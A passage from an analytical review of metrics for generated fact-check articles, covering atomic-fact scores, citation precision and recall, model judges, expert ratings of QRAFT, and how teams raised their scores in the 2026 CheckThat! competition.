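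The score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. Min and colleagues used biographies because they come reasonably close to meeting these conditions. Fact-checks often don't meet them, because one fact may decide the verdict while the rest are background, and the evidence documents may include pages that make the false claim, such as the tweets sharing the fake Greta Thunberg screenshot. A program could use those pages to mark the hoax as supported.

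Even when the assumptions hold, a perfect score does not mean that the article makes its case. Suppose a campaigner says that visits to a town's library halved because the council cut its opening hours. A fact-checker rates this false, and a program writes:

> The library had 80,000 visits in 2023 and 40,000 in 2024. A burst pipe kept it closed from January to June 2024. The council cut its opening hours in October 2024.

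These sentences contain five atomic facts: the two visitor figures, the burst pipe, the closure and the cut in hours. If the evidence documents support all five, the score is 100%. But the article never explains why the claim is false. It needs to add that closing for six months would by itself reduce the library's visits by about half, and that the shorter hours applied only to the last three months of the year.

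Adding that explanation could lower the score, because no document states it. If the program counts it as a sixth fact and finds no supporting passage, the score falls to 5/6, or 83%, even though the article is now much better.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found similar difficulties with more complex writing. One example is the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting it into smaller facts loses the connection it asserts. When annotators checked 320 claims from a range of generated texts against Google results, they found support for only 55%. They marked fewer than 3% as contradicted and the rest as inconclusive, in some cases because no result confirmed how the parts of the claim were related.

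### True facts that add up to something false

Facts that are each correct can also mislead when combined. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked language models for biographies of people who share a name with somebody else on Wikipedia. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure. Wikipedia supports each fact separately, so the biography scores 100% even though it combines two different men.

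D-FActScore modifies FActScore to catch text that mixes up people's identities. It groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, then checks the whole group against one person's page. When people applied both measures to text from the two models that mixed up identities, the D-FActScore results were 8% to 16% lower. Fact-checks could need the same safeguard for two bills with similar names or two reports from the same agency.

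The order of events can mislead too. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, used GPT-4o-mini to break summaries of books and television episodes into events and write new versions with the events in a different order. In one, a woman's outing with another man seems to provoke her partner's violence, when in fact the violence came first. FActScore got 50.45 at separating accurate summaries from misleading ones, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini reached only 64.23 when it judged each summary as a whole.

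Newer models would probably improve on the second figure. They would help FActScore much less, because the accurate and misleading versions contain nearly the same facts. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose DoveScore, which also checks the order of events. That check would be useful for the library article, which would support the campaigner's false claim if it implied that the council cut the hours before visits fell.

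### Which facts to count

FActScore extracts everything in a text, including opinions and hypothetical examples that no source could confirm. VeriScore, the measure that Song and colleagues propose, keeps only claims about an event or state that somebody could verify. It also gives credit for saying enough, since a text with one true fact would otherwise get a perfect score. If a text has *n* claims, *S* of them supported, and *K* is the number expected for that kind of text, then:

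precision = S / n

recall = the smaller of S / K and 1

The final score is F1, which combines precision and recall. K is the median number of claims that the tested models produced. If K were 10, the library article would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Adding five true facts about the building's architecture would raise the F1 to 1. An article with too few facts gets a lower recall, regardless of which facts are missing.

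The way a program divides a text into facts also affects the score. *Molecular Facts* (2024) reports that the average number of facts per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method. One method might treat an athlete's medal, the championship and the year as a single fact, while another might count three. If all facts have equal weight, a detail split into three counts three times as much as one left whole.

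Later work has mainly made these checks cheaper to run or more accurate. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore with the same three assumptions, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up VeriScore. Researchers still use the approach with current models. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes about individual facts, but checking them separately still does not test the argument.

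FActScore results also depend on the knowledge source. In *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, Sahnan and colleagues used the human-written fact-check articles as the source, which brings back the single-reference problem. If the human article about the library never mentioned the burst pipe, a generated article would score lower for mentioning it, even if its evidence included the closure notice. Using the evidence documents as the source would avoid this, but a program would then have to distinguish reliable documents from those that only repeat the claim.

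### Four ways to score citations

A fact can be true while its citation is useless to a reader who wants to check it. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced two scores for this, citation precision and citation recall. The 2026 CheckThat! competition used a version of both, which Hasan and colleagues describe, and added evidence coverage. Sahnan's study measured invented citations. The definitions are:

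- *Citation recall* is the share of cited sentences that their sources, taken together, entail.
- *Citation precision* is the share of cited sentences that pass this test and also need every source, so that removing any one would break the entailment.
- *Evidence coverage* is the share of the supplied evidence documents that the article cites.
- The *invented-citation rate* is the share of cited web addresses that are not among the supplied documents.

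Suppose the program writing about the library had five documents: the visitor figures, a newspaper report on the burst pipe, the library's closure notice, a survey of library users, and the council minutes recording the cut in hours. It cites them like this:

| Sentence | Sources cited | Do they support it together? | Is every source needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in 2023 and 2024 | Visitor figures | Yes | Yes |
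| Burst pipe and closure | Newspaper report, closure notice | Yes | No, either would be enough |
| Cut in opening hours | User survey, an invented address | No | Not applicable |

Two of the three sentences have enough support from their citations, so citation recall is 67%. Only the first sentence also needs every source it cites, so citation precision is 33%. The article cites four of the five documents, so evidence coverage is 80%. One of its five citations is invented, so the rate of invented citations is 20%. Its FActScore against the five documents is still 100%, because the council minutes, which the article doesn't cite, confirm the date of the cut.

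Coverage counts a document as used if its address appears as a citation, regardless of what the sentence says. It therefore counts the user survey as used, although the survey has no information about when the hours changed. An article also scores higher if it cites every document provided, whereas a human writer would leave out the irrelevant ones. Coverage falls even when the documents left out are WatClaimCheck files that contain only menus or cookie notices.

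The second sentence loses its precision mark because it cites two independent sources, although the fact-checkers' code of principles calls for more than one source for each key element of a claim. The original rule is more lenient. According to *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), a citation counts as irrelevant only if its source cannot support the sentence alone and the other sources still support the sentence without it. The newspaper report and the closure notice would both pass. The paper argues that even this rule may penalise extra citations too heavily.

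The competition scores only cited sentences, so a writer can also gain by citing less. If the third sentence lost its two citations, it would no longer count. Recall would rise to 100%, precision would rise to 50%, and the invented-citation rate would fall to zero. Only coverage would get worse, falling to 60%, and readers would have no source for the date the council cut the hours.

The entailment classifier also makes errors. In Gao and colleagues' tests, automatic scores matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Human annotators accepted about a third of the citations that the classifier flagged as irrelevant. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's inability to recognise partial support, as when a source confirms only half of a sentence. A text-only classifier also cannot check a citation to an image, but *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025)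 adapts the two citation scores to documents that include other media.

Invented addresses are easier to detect, since a program only has to compare the cited addresses with the supplied ones. Sahnan and colleagues found that 2.30% of citations were invented when GPT-4o-mini wrote articles from a single instruction, and 1.29% when their system QRAFT wrote them. A low rate can be misleading. Without its instructions about structure and content, an early version of QRAFT cited pages by title and gave no addresses, so there was nothing to count. The measure also counts a real page from outside the supplied set as invented, and it does not test whether the page at a genuine address supports the sentence that cites it.

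### Language models as judges

A *model judge* reads the whole article, so in principle it can detect a gap in the argument. It may rate one article against written criteria, called a rubric, or compare two articles and pick the better one. Pairwise comparison avoids the need to define what a score of 4 means, but the winner may still be unfit to publish. For example, a judge might correctly pick the version of the library article with the missing explanation restored, but fail to detect the invented source.

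Sahnan and colleagues used Prometheus-2, a language model trained for grading, to apply their five-point scales. They warn that language models tend to give higher scores to text written by language models. This bias matters most when a generated article is compared with a human-written one. Model judges may also prefer longer texts, even when the extra text is repetitive.

In specialist subjects, a model judge may also lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake. Szymanski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared model judges with experts in dietetics and mental health, fields chosen because assessing answers in them takes practical experience as well as analysis. A fact-checking rubric that asks whether an article "presents the evidence well" likewise leaves the judge to decide, without guidance, what a speaker implied or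 whether a source is good enough.

### Giving the judge an expert's notes

Research on long reports suggests that expert notes can help the judge. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that search for information and write reports on specialist questions. It started with 50 difficult exam questions with known answers. For each, an expert wrote a request for a report and a list of points that a good report should contain, and a second expert reviewed both. The judge received this list along with 101 general rubric items, and scored each item from 1 to 10.

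To test the judges, the researchers collected two expert ratings for each of 45 reports. They added parts of the method one at a time and averaged the results for five model judges. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares their rankings. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement. The last column gives the share of report pairs that the judge and the expert put in the same order.

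| What the judge received | Pearson | Spearman | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall rating | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Broad dimensions of quality added | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Detailed rubric items added | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Expert notes on the question added | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| *Two human experts, for comparison* | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The detailed rubric did not improve agreement by itself, but the notes on each question did. The five judges also agreed more with one another once they had the notes. The notes may have helped because a general instruction such as "check for gaps in the reasoning" is useful only to someone who knows what the reasoning should contain. The judges' correlations with experts remained slightly below those between experts, and 45 reports is a small sample.

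Han and colleagues also check claims that have no citation of their own. If a sentence depends on an earlier one, their program tests it against the earlier sentence's source. Leaving out a citation could therefore no longer exempt a claim from checking, as long as the program can trace the connection.

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead had Claude Opus 4.8 write the criteria. The model used Wikipedia to build a tree of related topics for each subject, then wrote requests for reports and 44,102 yes-or-no criteria, about 306 per report. A report meets a criterion if it covers a particular relationship between two topics. One score measures how many branches of the tree a report covers, another measures how far it follows them, and an overall score combines the two. This method can penalise a report for leaving something out, which FActScore cannot do.

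Three experts who had not written any of the criteria rated 72 reports. Within each subject, the overall scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.833 with the experts' ratings. A simple count of the criteria met reached only 0.597, so accounting for the structure of the subject made a large difference. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also fairly reliable in its individual judgments, with a macro-F1 of 0.893 against human-reviewed labels.

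The choice of model to write the criteria may have affected the scores. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the original benchmark. It still came first on average when the researchers rebuilt ten cases with Kimi K2.6, a model from a different company, but its lead over the other three models shrank. A benchmark for fact-check articles could have the same problem if one company's model wrote both the criteria and some of the articles.

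### What fact-checks would need

DEER's method would suit fact-checks if someone could write equally good notes for each claim. For the library claim, the notes would state that the closure explains the fall in visits and that the cut in hours came too late to do so. The notes have to include these links between the facts, not just a list of topics, because the first version of the article already mentions the closure, the visits and the cut.

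Writing these notes takes expert time. DEER needed notes for only 50 questions, while the CheckThat! test set has 1,158 claims. A model could extract the points from each published fact-check and a fact-checker could correct them, but the notes would then reflect one organisation's choice of argument. Fact-checkers from other organisations would have to review the notes and add acceptable alternatives.

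Editors would also need to be able to tell from the scores which articles are ready to publish. Correlations measure how similarly judges and experts rank reports, and agreement is easier when some reports are much worse than others. They do not establish a minimum score for publication. In a simple average of 101 items, lowering one item from 10 to 1 reduces the score by only about 0.09, even if that item concerns a fabricated quotation. An editor would reject the article for the fabrication alone, so a judge would need to report such errors separately from the average.

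## The same articles scored by metrics and by fact-checkers

Automatic scores can help an editor judge whether an article is fit to publish only if fact-checkers have also judged articles of the same kind. In *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, Sahnan and colleagues scored articles from their system, QRAFT, with automatic measures, then asked professional fact-checkers to rate a small set of articles without telling them who or what had written each one. QRAFT led on several of the automatic measures, but the fact-checkers rated it well below the human-written articles and barely above what a small model produced from a single instruction.

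### How QRAFT writes an article

QRAFT divides the writing among three *agents*, language models with separate instructions and jobs. Truong and Tian note that it runs on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024.

1. The Planner goes through the evidence documents, extracts the key facts that bear on the claim, and uses them to outline the article.
2. The Writer turns the outline and the facts into a full draft.
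3. The Editor reads the draft and asks the Writer ten questions about it. It turns the conversation into a list of edits, which the agents use to revise the draft. They can repeat this for up to five rounds.

The arrangement imitates a newsroom, where an editor sends a draft back with questions. The researchers also instructed QRAFT on what an article should contain, based on the preferences of the fact-checkers they had interviewed.

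A first draft of the invented burglary article might give the two police totals and the 180 thefts from sheds and garages, then stop. If the Editor asked what the shed thefts have to do with the mayor's claim, the answer would have to include the missing calculation. But the Editor is itself a language model and may not notice that the calculation is missing. It also cannot get new evidence, whereas a human editor could tell the reporter to phone the police.

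Repeated questioning also costs money. Truong and Tian built a system that writes each article in one pass with a small open model, and they estimate that it costs about a tenth as much to run as a system that relies on OpenAI's models. They concede that improving the reasoning may still require a loop like QRAFT's.

### What the automatic scores showed

Sahnan and colleagues tested QRAFT on the 1,227 claims from ExClaim and AmbiguousSnopes, and compared it with four other systems:

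- *Vanilla-GPT* is GPT-4o-mini with a single instruction to write the article.
- *Storm* is a system of several agents for writing long articles, which its developers designed to produce text like Wikipedia's.
- *JustiLM* is Zeng and Gao's system for writing justifications.
- *PRIMERA* is an older model for summarising several documents at once.

JustiLM and PRIMERA were not designed to write fact-check articles. JustiLM normally writes a single paragraph, and PRIMERA was trained to summarise, which experts regard as the wrong way to write a fact-check. Outperforming them is therefore little evidence that QRAFT's planning and editing are worth the added effort. Vanilla-GPT is a more useful comparison because it uses one of the same models as QRAFT without the three agents.

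QRAFT had the best FActScore. The next-best system scored 0.74, so about three quarters of its facts had support. Vanilla-GPT, which uses a single instruction, had the best entailment score, so a developer who looked only at entailment would choose it over QRAFT and save the cost of QRAFT's agents.

Both measures used the human-written article as their reference, so the choice of reference cannot explain the disagreement. They may disagree because entailment usually compares longer passages than FActScore does, and one added detail can prevent a match even if the rest of the passage agrees with the reference. Neither score shows which article a reader would find more convincing.

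The citation scores favoured QRAFT more clearly. It invented fewer citations than Vanilla-GPT. According to *New agentic framework tests whether AI can write fact-checking articles* (2026), published by MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where Sahnan is a doctoral student, QRAFT cited more than 90% of the available evidence and Vanilla-GPT about 30%. Claims in the very similar CheckThat! test set come with nearly eight documents on average. With that many documents, QRAFT would cite about seven per article and Vanilla-GPT two or three.

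That looks like a large improvement, but an article that cites seven of eight documents may include some that a human writer would have left out.

### What the fact-checkers thought of the articles

For the human ratings, the researchers used 12 claims about climate change, with four articles on each claim. Professional fact-checkers wrote one, and QRAFT, Storm and Vanilla-GPT generated one each. The reviewers rated the articles on several criteria, including publishability, or how close the draft was to something they could publish.

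| Who or what wrote the article | Average publishability |
|---|---|
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.83 |
| QRAFT | 3.25 |
| Vanilla-GPT | 3.16 |
| Storm | 2.00 |

The human-written articles scored 1.58 points higher on average than QRAFT's. QRAFT was only 0.09 ahead of Vanilla-GPT, which is about one point in total over 12 articles, so the two systems would have tied if a reviewer had scored one QRAFT article about a point lower. The results are good evidence that the human articles were better, but almost no evidence that fact-checkers prefer QRAFT's articles to those Vanilla-GPT writes from a single instruction.

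This is hard to reconcile with the citation scores, where QRAFT was far ahead. It cited three times as much of the evidence and invented fewer sources. Both improvements are worthwhile in themselves, and the interviewed experts had asked for good sourcing, but the articles were still not much closer to publication.

Storm's results show a similar gap between people and a model judge. Prometheus-2, the model that Sahnan and colleagues used for grading, gave Storm's articles an average of 4.65 for relevance, while the fact-checkers gave them 3.75. One possible reason is that "relevance" can mean either being on the same subject as a claim or helping to show whether the claim is true. A paragraph on the history of sea-level measurement is relevant to a claim about sea levels in the first sense, but fact-checkers look for the second. Storm produces roughly encyclopedia-style articles, which can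 include pages of material that is relevant only in the first sense. The known biases of model judges could have raised Storm's score further.

### Why the drafts were not ready

The reviewers complained about padding in both Storm's and QRAFT's articles. MBZUAI describes the padding as detail irrelevant to why a claim might or might not be true. QRAFT's high evidence coverage could be part of the cause, since an article that cites nearly every document has to say something about each one. The study did not test this, but an easy test would be prompting QRAFT to choose the three most useful documents and having fact-checkers rate the resulting article.

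A more serious complaint was that QRAFT sometimes presented relevant facts without explaining how they related to the claim. One expert had predicted this in the interviews, before seeing any generated article. Struß and colleagues, who include some of QRAFT's developers, later called this the main weakness of generated fact-checks, which in their view fail to build coherent arguments that explain the verdict. Like the missing explanation in the library example, this flaw does not necessarily lower FActScore or the citation scores. Ten questions from an Editor should have prompted QRAFT to add the missing explanation, but apparently they often did not.

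Articles also lost context that a fact-checker would have kept. For a climate claim, this might be the period a figure covers or the point the speaker was using it to make. A model can easily drop such context early on, when it condenses a long report into a few key facts. If the Planner leaves it out, the Writer may produce a smooth paragraph that gives the Editor no sign that anything is missing.

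Sahnan told MBZUAI that automatic evaluations only check whether the information in an article matches a reference, while people may be looking at other things. This is a fair description of FActScore and entailment as the study used them, so the single-reference problem is part of the explanation. It cannot be the whole explanation, because QRAFT also did better than Vanilla-GPT on evidence coverage and the rate of invented citations, which don't use the human-written article, and the reviewers hardly noticed the difference. Those two scores measure real aspects of an article's sourcing, but a good article also needs other qualities.

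The reviewers also doubted that a complete draft would save them much time, because they would have to check every argument against the cited sources before publishing it. They thought this would take nearly as long as writing the article themselves, though nobody timed them. They knew their own working methods well, but they may have misjudged how long an unfamiliar task would take, and fact-checkers who used such drafts every week might become faster.

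The task's setup may add to the fact-checker's work. By the time QRAFT starts writing, the fact-checker has already read the sources and reached a verdict, so probably has an argument in mind. QRAFT receives the verdict and the sources but not the argument, and has to construct its own. The fact-checker then has to follow a second line of reasoning and decide whether it is as good as the first. A tool that started from a few lines of the fact-checker's notes would have less of the argument to construct. This would fit Sahnan's report that the experts wanted more control over their tools. They did find the drafts useful for ideas about structure, which they could adopt without trusting any particular sentence.

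### A low score for the human articles

The human-written articles did poorly on *importance*, which concerns whether an article explains why its claim was worth checking. The same reviewers considered these articles almost ready to publish, which suggests that the low score was not due to careless writing.

A more likely reason is the difference in house rules that came up in the interviews, since some organisations do not ask writers for this explanation. QRAFT's instructions were based on the experts' preferences, which included this explanation, so they led it to add a passage that many human writers leave out.

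The low score is another reason not to average all the criteria into one measure of quality. An editor could take a minute to add a sentence about how widely a rumour had spread, but fixing a gap in the argument might mean going back to the sources. Publishability is a better guide because the reviewers decide how much each fault matters, although their answers will still reflect the habits of their workplaces.

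### How far to trust the ratings

With twelve claims on one topic and a small group of reviewers, the study can measure the gap between human and generated articles only roughly. The difference of 1.58 points is large enough that a bigger study would probably still find one, but it might be half as large for other subjects. Climate claims can often be checked against published data and scientific reports, which suits a program that works only from documents. Claims that require phone calls or local knowledge would probably be harder, but a simple hoax might need so little argument that a generated article could be good enough.

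The comparison also favours the human writers in some ways. Their articles had been through an organisation's normal editing before publication, while the generated ones were unedited drafts. A journalist may also have used interviews or images that were missing from the evidence documents. Hiding who wrote each article removes the most obvious source of bias, but a fact-checker might still recognise a published piece or a chatbot's usual phrasing. These points matter less for judging whether an editor could publish the draft today than for judging whether a model given everything the journalist had could write as well.

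### When raters preferred the generated text

People do not always prefer the human-written version. In *Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking*, Russo, Menini and colleagues (2025) compared what they call verdicts, which are explanations of a few sentences on why a claim is true or false.

The claims came from Full Fact. A second dataset, VerMouth, contains the same claims rewritten as social media posts, some with an added emotion such as anger or fear. For the human ratings, a search program retrieved material from a collection of Full Fact's finished articles, and Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023, wrote a reply to the claim. The researchers prompted the model either with an instruction alone or with an instruction and one example. They also trained versions of it on about 200 examples of each style of claim.

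Three volunteers, a senior researcher and two master's graduates, then compared the texts. They were experts in language technology and knew about misinformation on social media, but they were not fact-checkers. Each of the 72 claims had four texts, the reference and three generated ones, which made six possible pairs. The volunteers judged which text in a pair gave more information to support its position, which responded better to the emotion in the claim, and which was the better reply overall. This produced 1,296 judgments.

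The volunteers strongly preferred the two prompted versions for information, and on average also preferred them overall. The reference texts and the trained models' texts did better on emotion. Agreement between the volunteers was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.7. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

Russo and colleagues also compared the generated texts with the references automatically, which gave a different order. They used BARTScore, which estimates how likely a language model is to produce one text from another. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero indicate greater similarity. When the model worked from full articles, the trained versions averaged −2.59, the instruction alone −2.73, and the instruction with an example −2.90. The trained versions were the most like the references, but the volunteers mostly preferred the other two. The single-reference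 problem arises here too, although the texts are only a few sentences long. Russo and colleagues found that a generated text could be faithful to its source and still differ from the reference, because the source contained several arguments and the model had used a different one.

The volunteers' preferences do not show that the model was better at fact-checking than Full Fact. One claim used in the study was that nearly half of people who catch Covid develop depression afterwards. Full Fact replied in two sentences that the research had measured how common depression was among people who had had Covid, but not whether it began after the infection. Given only the instruction, which set a limit of three sentences, the model wrote five. It gave the figure of 48% and added that the research had no comparison group and did not account for the normal rate of depression in Bangladesh, where it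 was done.

The last sentence of the longer reply said the study suggested that people with depression may be more likely to have long-term symptoms after Covid. None of the ten passages that the search program retrieved supports this, so a fact-checker would have to remove the sentence, even if the rest of the reply was more informative than Full Fact's. A reader who was asked which reply contained more information would still naturally choose the longer one.

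Full Fact also writes its short verdicts to accompany a full article, so they can leave out evidence that the article contains. Russo and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the preference. It fits their finding that the prompted versions had their biggest lead on claims in their original wording, where the reference was Full Fact's own text. For the social media and emotional versions of the claims, the reference texts were ChatGPT drafts that people had corrected, so those comparisons were not purely between human and machine writing.

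The model's task was also easier than QRAFT's, because it was shortening an article in which a journalist had already made the argument. Russo and colleagues also tried a more realistic version, replacing Full Fact's articles with the sources they cited. The search program's first ten passages then included at least one from the right set of sources for only 68% of the claims in their original wording, whereas with the finished articles it had always found a suitable passage. The automatic scores for the generated texts were mostly a little lower. The researchers thought that most of these texts were still faithful and informative, but the volunteers did not rate them.

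The two studies suggest that a model can make a finished argument easier to use but falls short when it has to construct the argument itself. They differ in too many other ways to prove this. A direct test would have the same fact-checkers rate short and full texts, each written once from the finished article and once from its sources.

### Newer models

QRAFT's results come from models that are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the expert ratings with newer ones. The closest thing to a repeat is the baseline for the 2026 CheckThat! competition, in which GPT-5-mini wrote articles from a single instruction for nearly the same set of claims. Truong and Tian report that it cited 32.9% of the evidence documents, only slightly more than the roughly 30% for GPT-4o-mini in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the organisers cut each document to 4,000 characters, so the newer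 model received only the first part of long ones. Still, it suggests that a newer model does not cite many more of its sources unless instructed to. The competition has no ratings from fact-checkers, so it is unclear whether the newer model's arguments are better.

Ghafoor and colleagues tested newer models on 84 misrepresented health studies and divided GPT-5's explanations into 158 lines of argument. Of these, 6.3% contained something that the scientific paper did not support. Another 12.0% were faithful to the paper but failed a further check, nearly always because they did not fully justify the verdict. Inadequate arguments were also more common than unsupported ones for Qwen3-32B and Claude Opus 4.7, though only slightly. The rates are fairly low, but the pattern resembles the reviewers' complaint about QRAFT, whose facts were relevant but did not always lead to the conclusion.

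The explanations were much shorter than articles, and language models rather than fact-checkers judged whether an argument was sufficient. In a small extra test with ten false claims from 2025 and 2026, 64.7% of GPT-5's arguments matched those of the human experts, compared with 19.0% in the main test. Ten claims are too few to explain the difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that a current model would get the same ratings as QRAFT did.

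## What systems did to score well in the 2026 CheckThat! competition

The 2026 CheckThat! competition was the first in which research teams wrote full fact-check articles about the same claims and a program scored the articles. Papers by three of the teams explain what raised their scores. Some of the methods would make an article less useful to a reader, and one adds a statement that can be false.

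### Rules and results

Teams received 1,158 test claims, each with its speaker, verdict and evidence documents. The organisers kept the human-written articles, which average 2,105 words, hidden. Galat and Rizoiu's counts of claims from each fact-checking organisation imply that the test set contains all 987 ExClaim claims and 171 from AmbiguousSnopes, fewer than the 220 that Struß and colleagues had announced. PolitiFact checked 686 of the claims, or 59%.

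The final score is the plain average of entailment, citation precision, citation recall and evidence coverage. The official rules, on CheckThat! Lab's *Task 3* page, require each citation to be in brackets after the sentence and begin with the word "source". Other formats lose marks. Galat and Rizoiu examined 20 sample articles by the open model K2-V2 and found that five had the wrong format and got no credit for citation precision or recall.

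The test phase ran from 24 April to 10 May 2026, and the organisers published the leaderboard on 14 May:

| Rank | Team | Final score | Evidence coverage | Citation precision | Citation recall | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outsider | 0.546 | 0.563 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.278 |
| 2 | UTS | 0.484 | 0.996 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.341 |
| 3 | DS@GT | 0.428 | 0.902 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.295 |
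| 4 | Facty | 0.427 | 0.995 | 0.231 | 0.254 | 0.229 |
| 5 | UCPH RMT | 0.419 | 0.993 | 0.144 | 0.174 | 0.364 |
| 6 | Ro | 0.398 | 0.343 | 0.463 | 0.463 | 0.321 |
| 7 | Team AKSH | 0.378 | 0.564 | 0.301 | 0.318 | 0.329 |
| 8 | SourceMinds | 0.329 | 0.394 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.245 |
| 9 | CheckMate | 0.328 | 0.391 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.221 |
| 10 | KNU Fact | 0.312 | 0.440 | 0.287 | 0.295 | 0.227 |
| 11 | Shtian | 0.220 | 0.210 | 0.194 | 0.198 | 0.279 |
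| – | Baseline (GPT-5-mini) | 0.272 | 0.329 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.298 |

Truong and Tian, who entered as DS@GT, write that nine teams took part, but Galat and Rizoiu, who entered as UTS, list eleven. Both papers give the same scores for DS@GT and the baseline, so they describe the same results, and eleven is the correct number of entries. Some people may have submitted more than one entry. The entry name "Shtian" resembles the name of Shuyu Tian of DS@GT, but even if Tian submitted both entries, that would explain only one of the two extra teams.

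Teams could submit as often as they liked. Under the official rules, only the last valid submission would count, but Galat and Rizoiu say that the best one did. Which rule applied probably made little difference to UTS, because its two strongest versions were only 0.004 apart on the average of the three citation-based scores.

Each of the four scores makes up a quarter of the total, but coverage affected the ranking much more than entailment did. Entailment ranged from 0.221 to 0.364, so it could account for a difference of at most 0.036 between two teams' final scores. Coverage ranged from 0.210 to 0.996 and could account for a difference of up to 0.197. Apart from Outsider, every team with coverage above 0.9 finished ahead of every team with coverage below 0.9.

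If the final score had left out coverage and averaged the other three measures, Ro would have moved from sixth to second and UTS from second to fourth. Facty and UCPH RMT, fourth and fifth on the actual leaderboard, would have fallen below the baseline. Seven of the eleven teams, including the winner, scored below the baseline on entailment, the only measure that uses the human-written article.

### One copied sentence per source

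The UTS system came second without using a language model to write anything. For each claim, a fixed template produces an opening sentence, one sentence for each evidence document, and a conclusion. The sentence for each document is the first usable sentence on the page, preceded by "According to" and the website's name.

For the invented claim that library visits halved because the council cut opening hours, an article in this style might read as follows, with the citations left out:

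> A campaigner says that visits to the town's library halved because the council cut its opening hours. According to the library's website, the library publishes its visitor figures every January. According to the local newspaper, a burst pipe has flooded the reading room. According to the council's website, the meeting began at 7 pm. The claim is false.

Each of the three middle sentences accurately repeats its source, and an article that continued this way would cite every document. But it would leave out how long the library was closed and when the council cut the hours, so a reader would have no reason to accept the verdict.

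Galat and Rizoiu tested the template on 3,372 other claims from WatClaimCheck, whose human-written articles they could see. It scored 0.496 with copied sentences alone and 0.516 with "According to" and the website's name added. The attribution raised citation precision and recall by 0.035 and entailment by 0.010, although it supplies no new evidence or reasoning. Writing that the website "states that" something is true worked just as well.

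The other improvement was to check each copied sentence with Llama-3.2-1B, the very small language model that the official scorer uses to judge citations. UTS gave it the scorer's instructions. If the model rejects a sentence, the system tries the next one on the page, and if it rejects them all, the system returns to its original choice. With this check and "According to", the score reached 0.524.

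They also tried choosing the sentence most relevant to the claim, as a human writer would. This scored lower on citation recall than taking the first usable sentence. The relevant sentences often contained hedges or reported what someone else had said, and the small model was less likely to classify them as supported. Fact-checkers often rely on such sentences, for example when an official report gives an estimate with a warning about its limits.

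UTS's official citation scores are also surprisingly low for copied text, at 0.299 for both precision and recall. A web page supports a sentence copied from it, so a reliable judge should accept nearly all of UTS's citations, except where a file is empty or the copied text is part of a menu. The low scores are also hard to reconcile with Galat and Rizoiu's description of the small model as generous towards short copied sentences. Defective files and the added website names may explain some of the failures, but probably not a failure rate of about 70%. A low citation score in this competition is therefore weak evidence that an article misrepresents its sources.

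The figure also depended on how the program recognised citations. UTS scored 0.389 for precision and recall during the test phase, but this fell to 0.299 after the organisers corrected the part of the program that finds citations. The correction lowered UTS's final score by 0.045, more than the 0.027 it had gained from all its template improvements. Third, fourth and fifth place were only 0.009 apart, so their order means little.

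### Why language-model drafts scored lower

UTS also tried having language models write the articles, but these scored lower than the templates. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.026 lower than the basic template on 29 claims. The 30-billion-parameter version scored 0.070 lower than the improved template on 50 claims. Having the larger model rewrite only the opening lowered the score by 0.011.

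The two results do not establish Galat and Rizoiu's conclusion that a bigger model does not solve the problem, because the samples were small and the comparisons used different claims and different versions of the template. The improved template scored about 0.026 more than the basic one on their development claims, so the larger model would have trailed the basic template by closer to 0.044.

Their explanation for the low scores is more convincing, and it has little to do with whether the articles made good arguments. The models sometimes used the wrong citation format, and an article could lose all its citation credit for a single mistake. The models' sentences also matched the style of published fact-checks less closely than the template's did, which reduced the entailment score.

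Other experiments show that the score penalised ordinary features of journalism. Copying two sentences from each source instead of one lowered the final score by 0.014. Naming the organisation that had reviewed the claim lowered citation precision and recall by 0.037, because the cited page did not include that information. Readers of a real article might find the reviewer's name useful, and nobody would expect it to appear in the source.

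Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge that their template does not produce the "fluent long-form prose automated fact-check journalism ultimately needs". They recommend systems such as QRAFT for this, although fact-checkers preferred human-written articles to QRAFT's.

### Sources that "could not be accessed"

Truong and Tian's system writes prose with the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. It first discards documents that have fewer words than the claim or seem barely relevant to it. It groups the remaining documents by topic and selects up to ten sentences from each group, usually including at least one from every document. The model writes the article from these sentences and the supplied verdict. Another program then corrects badly formatted citations and, if the article mentions a document without citing it, adds a bare citation at the end.

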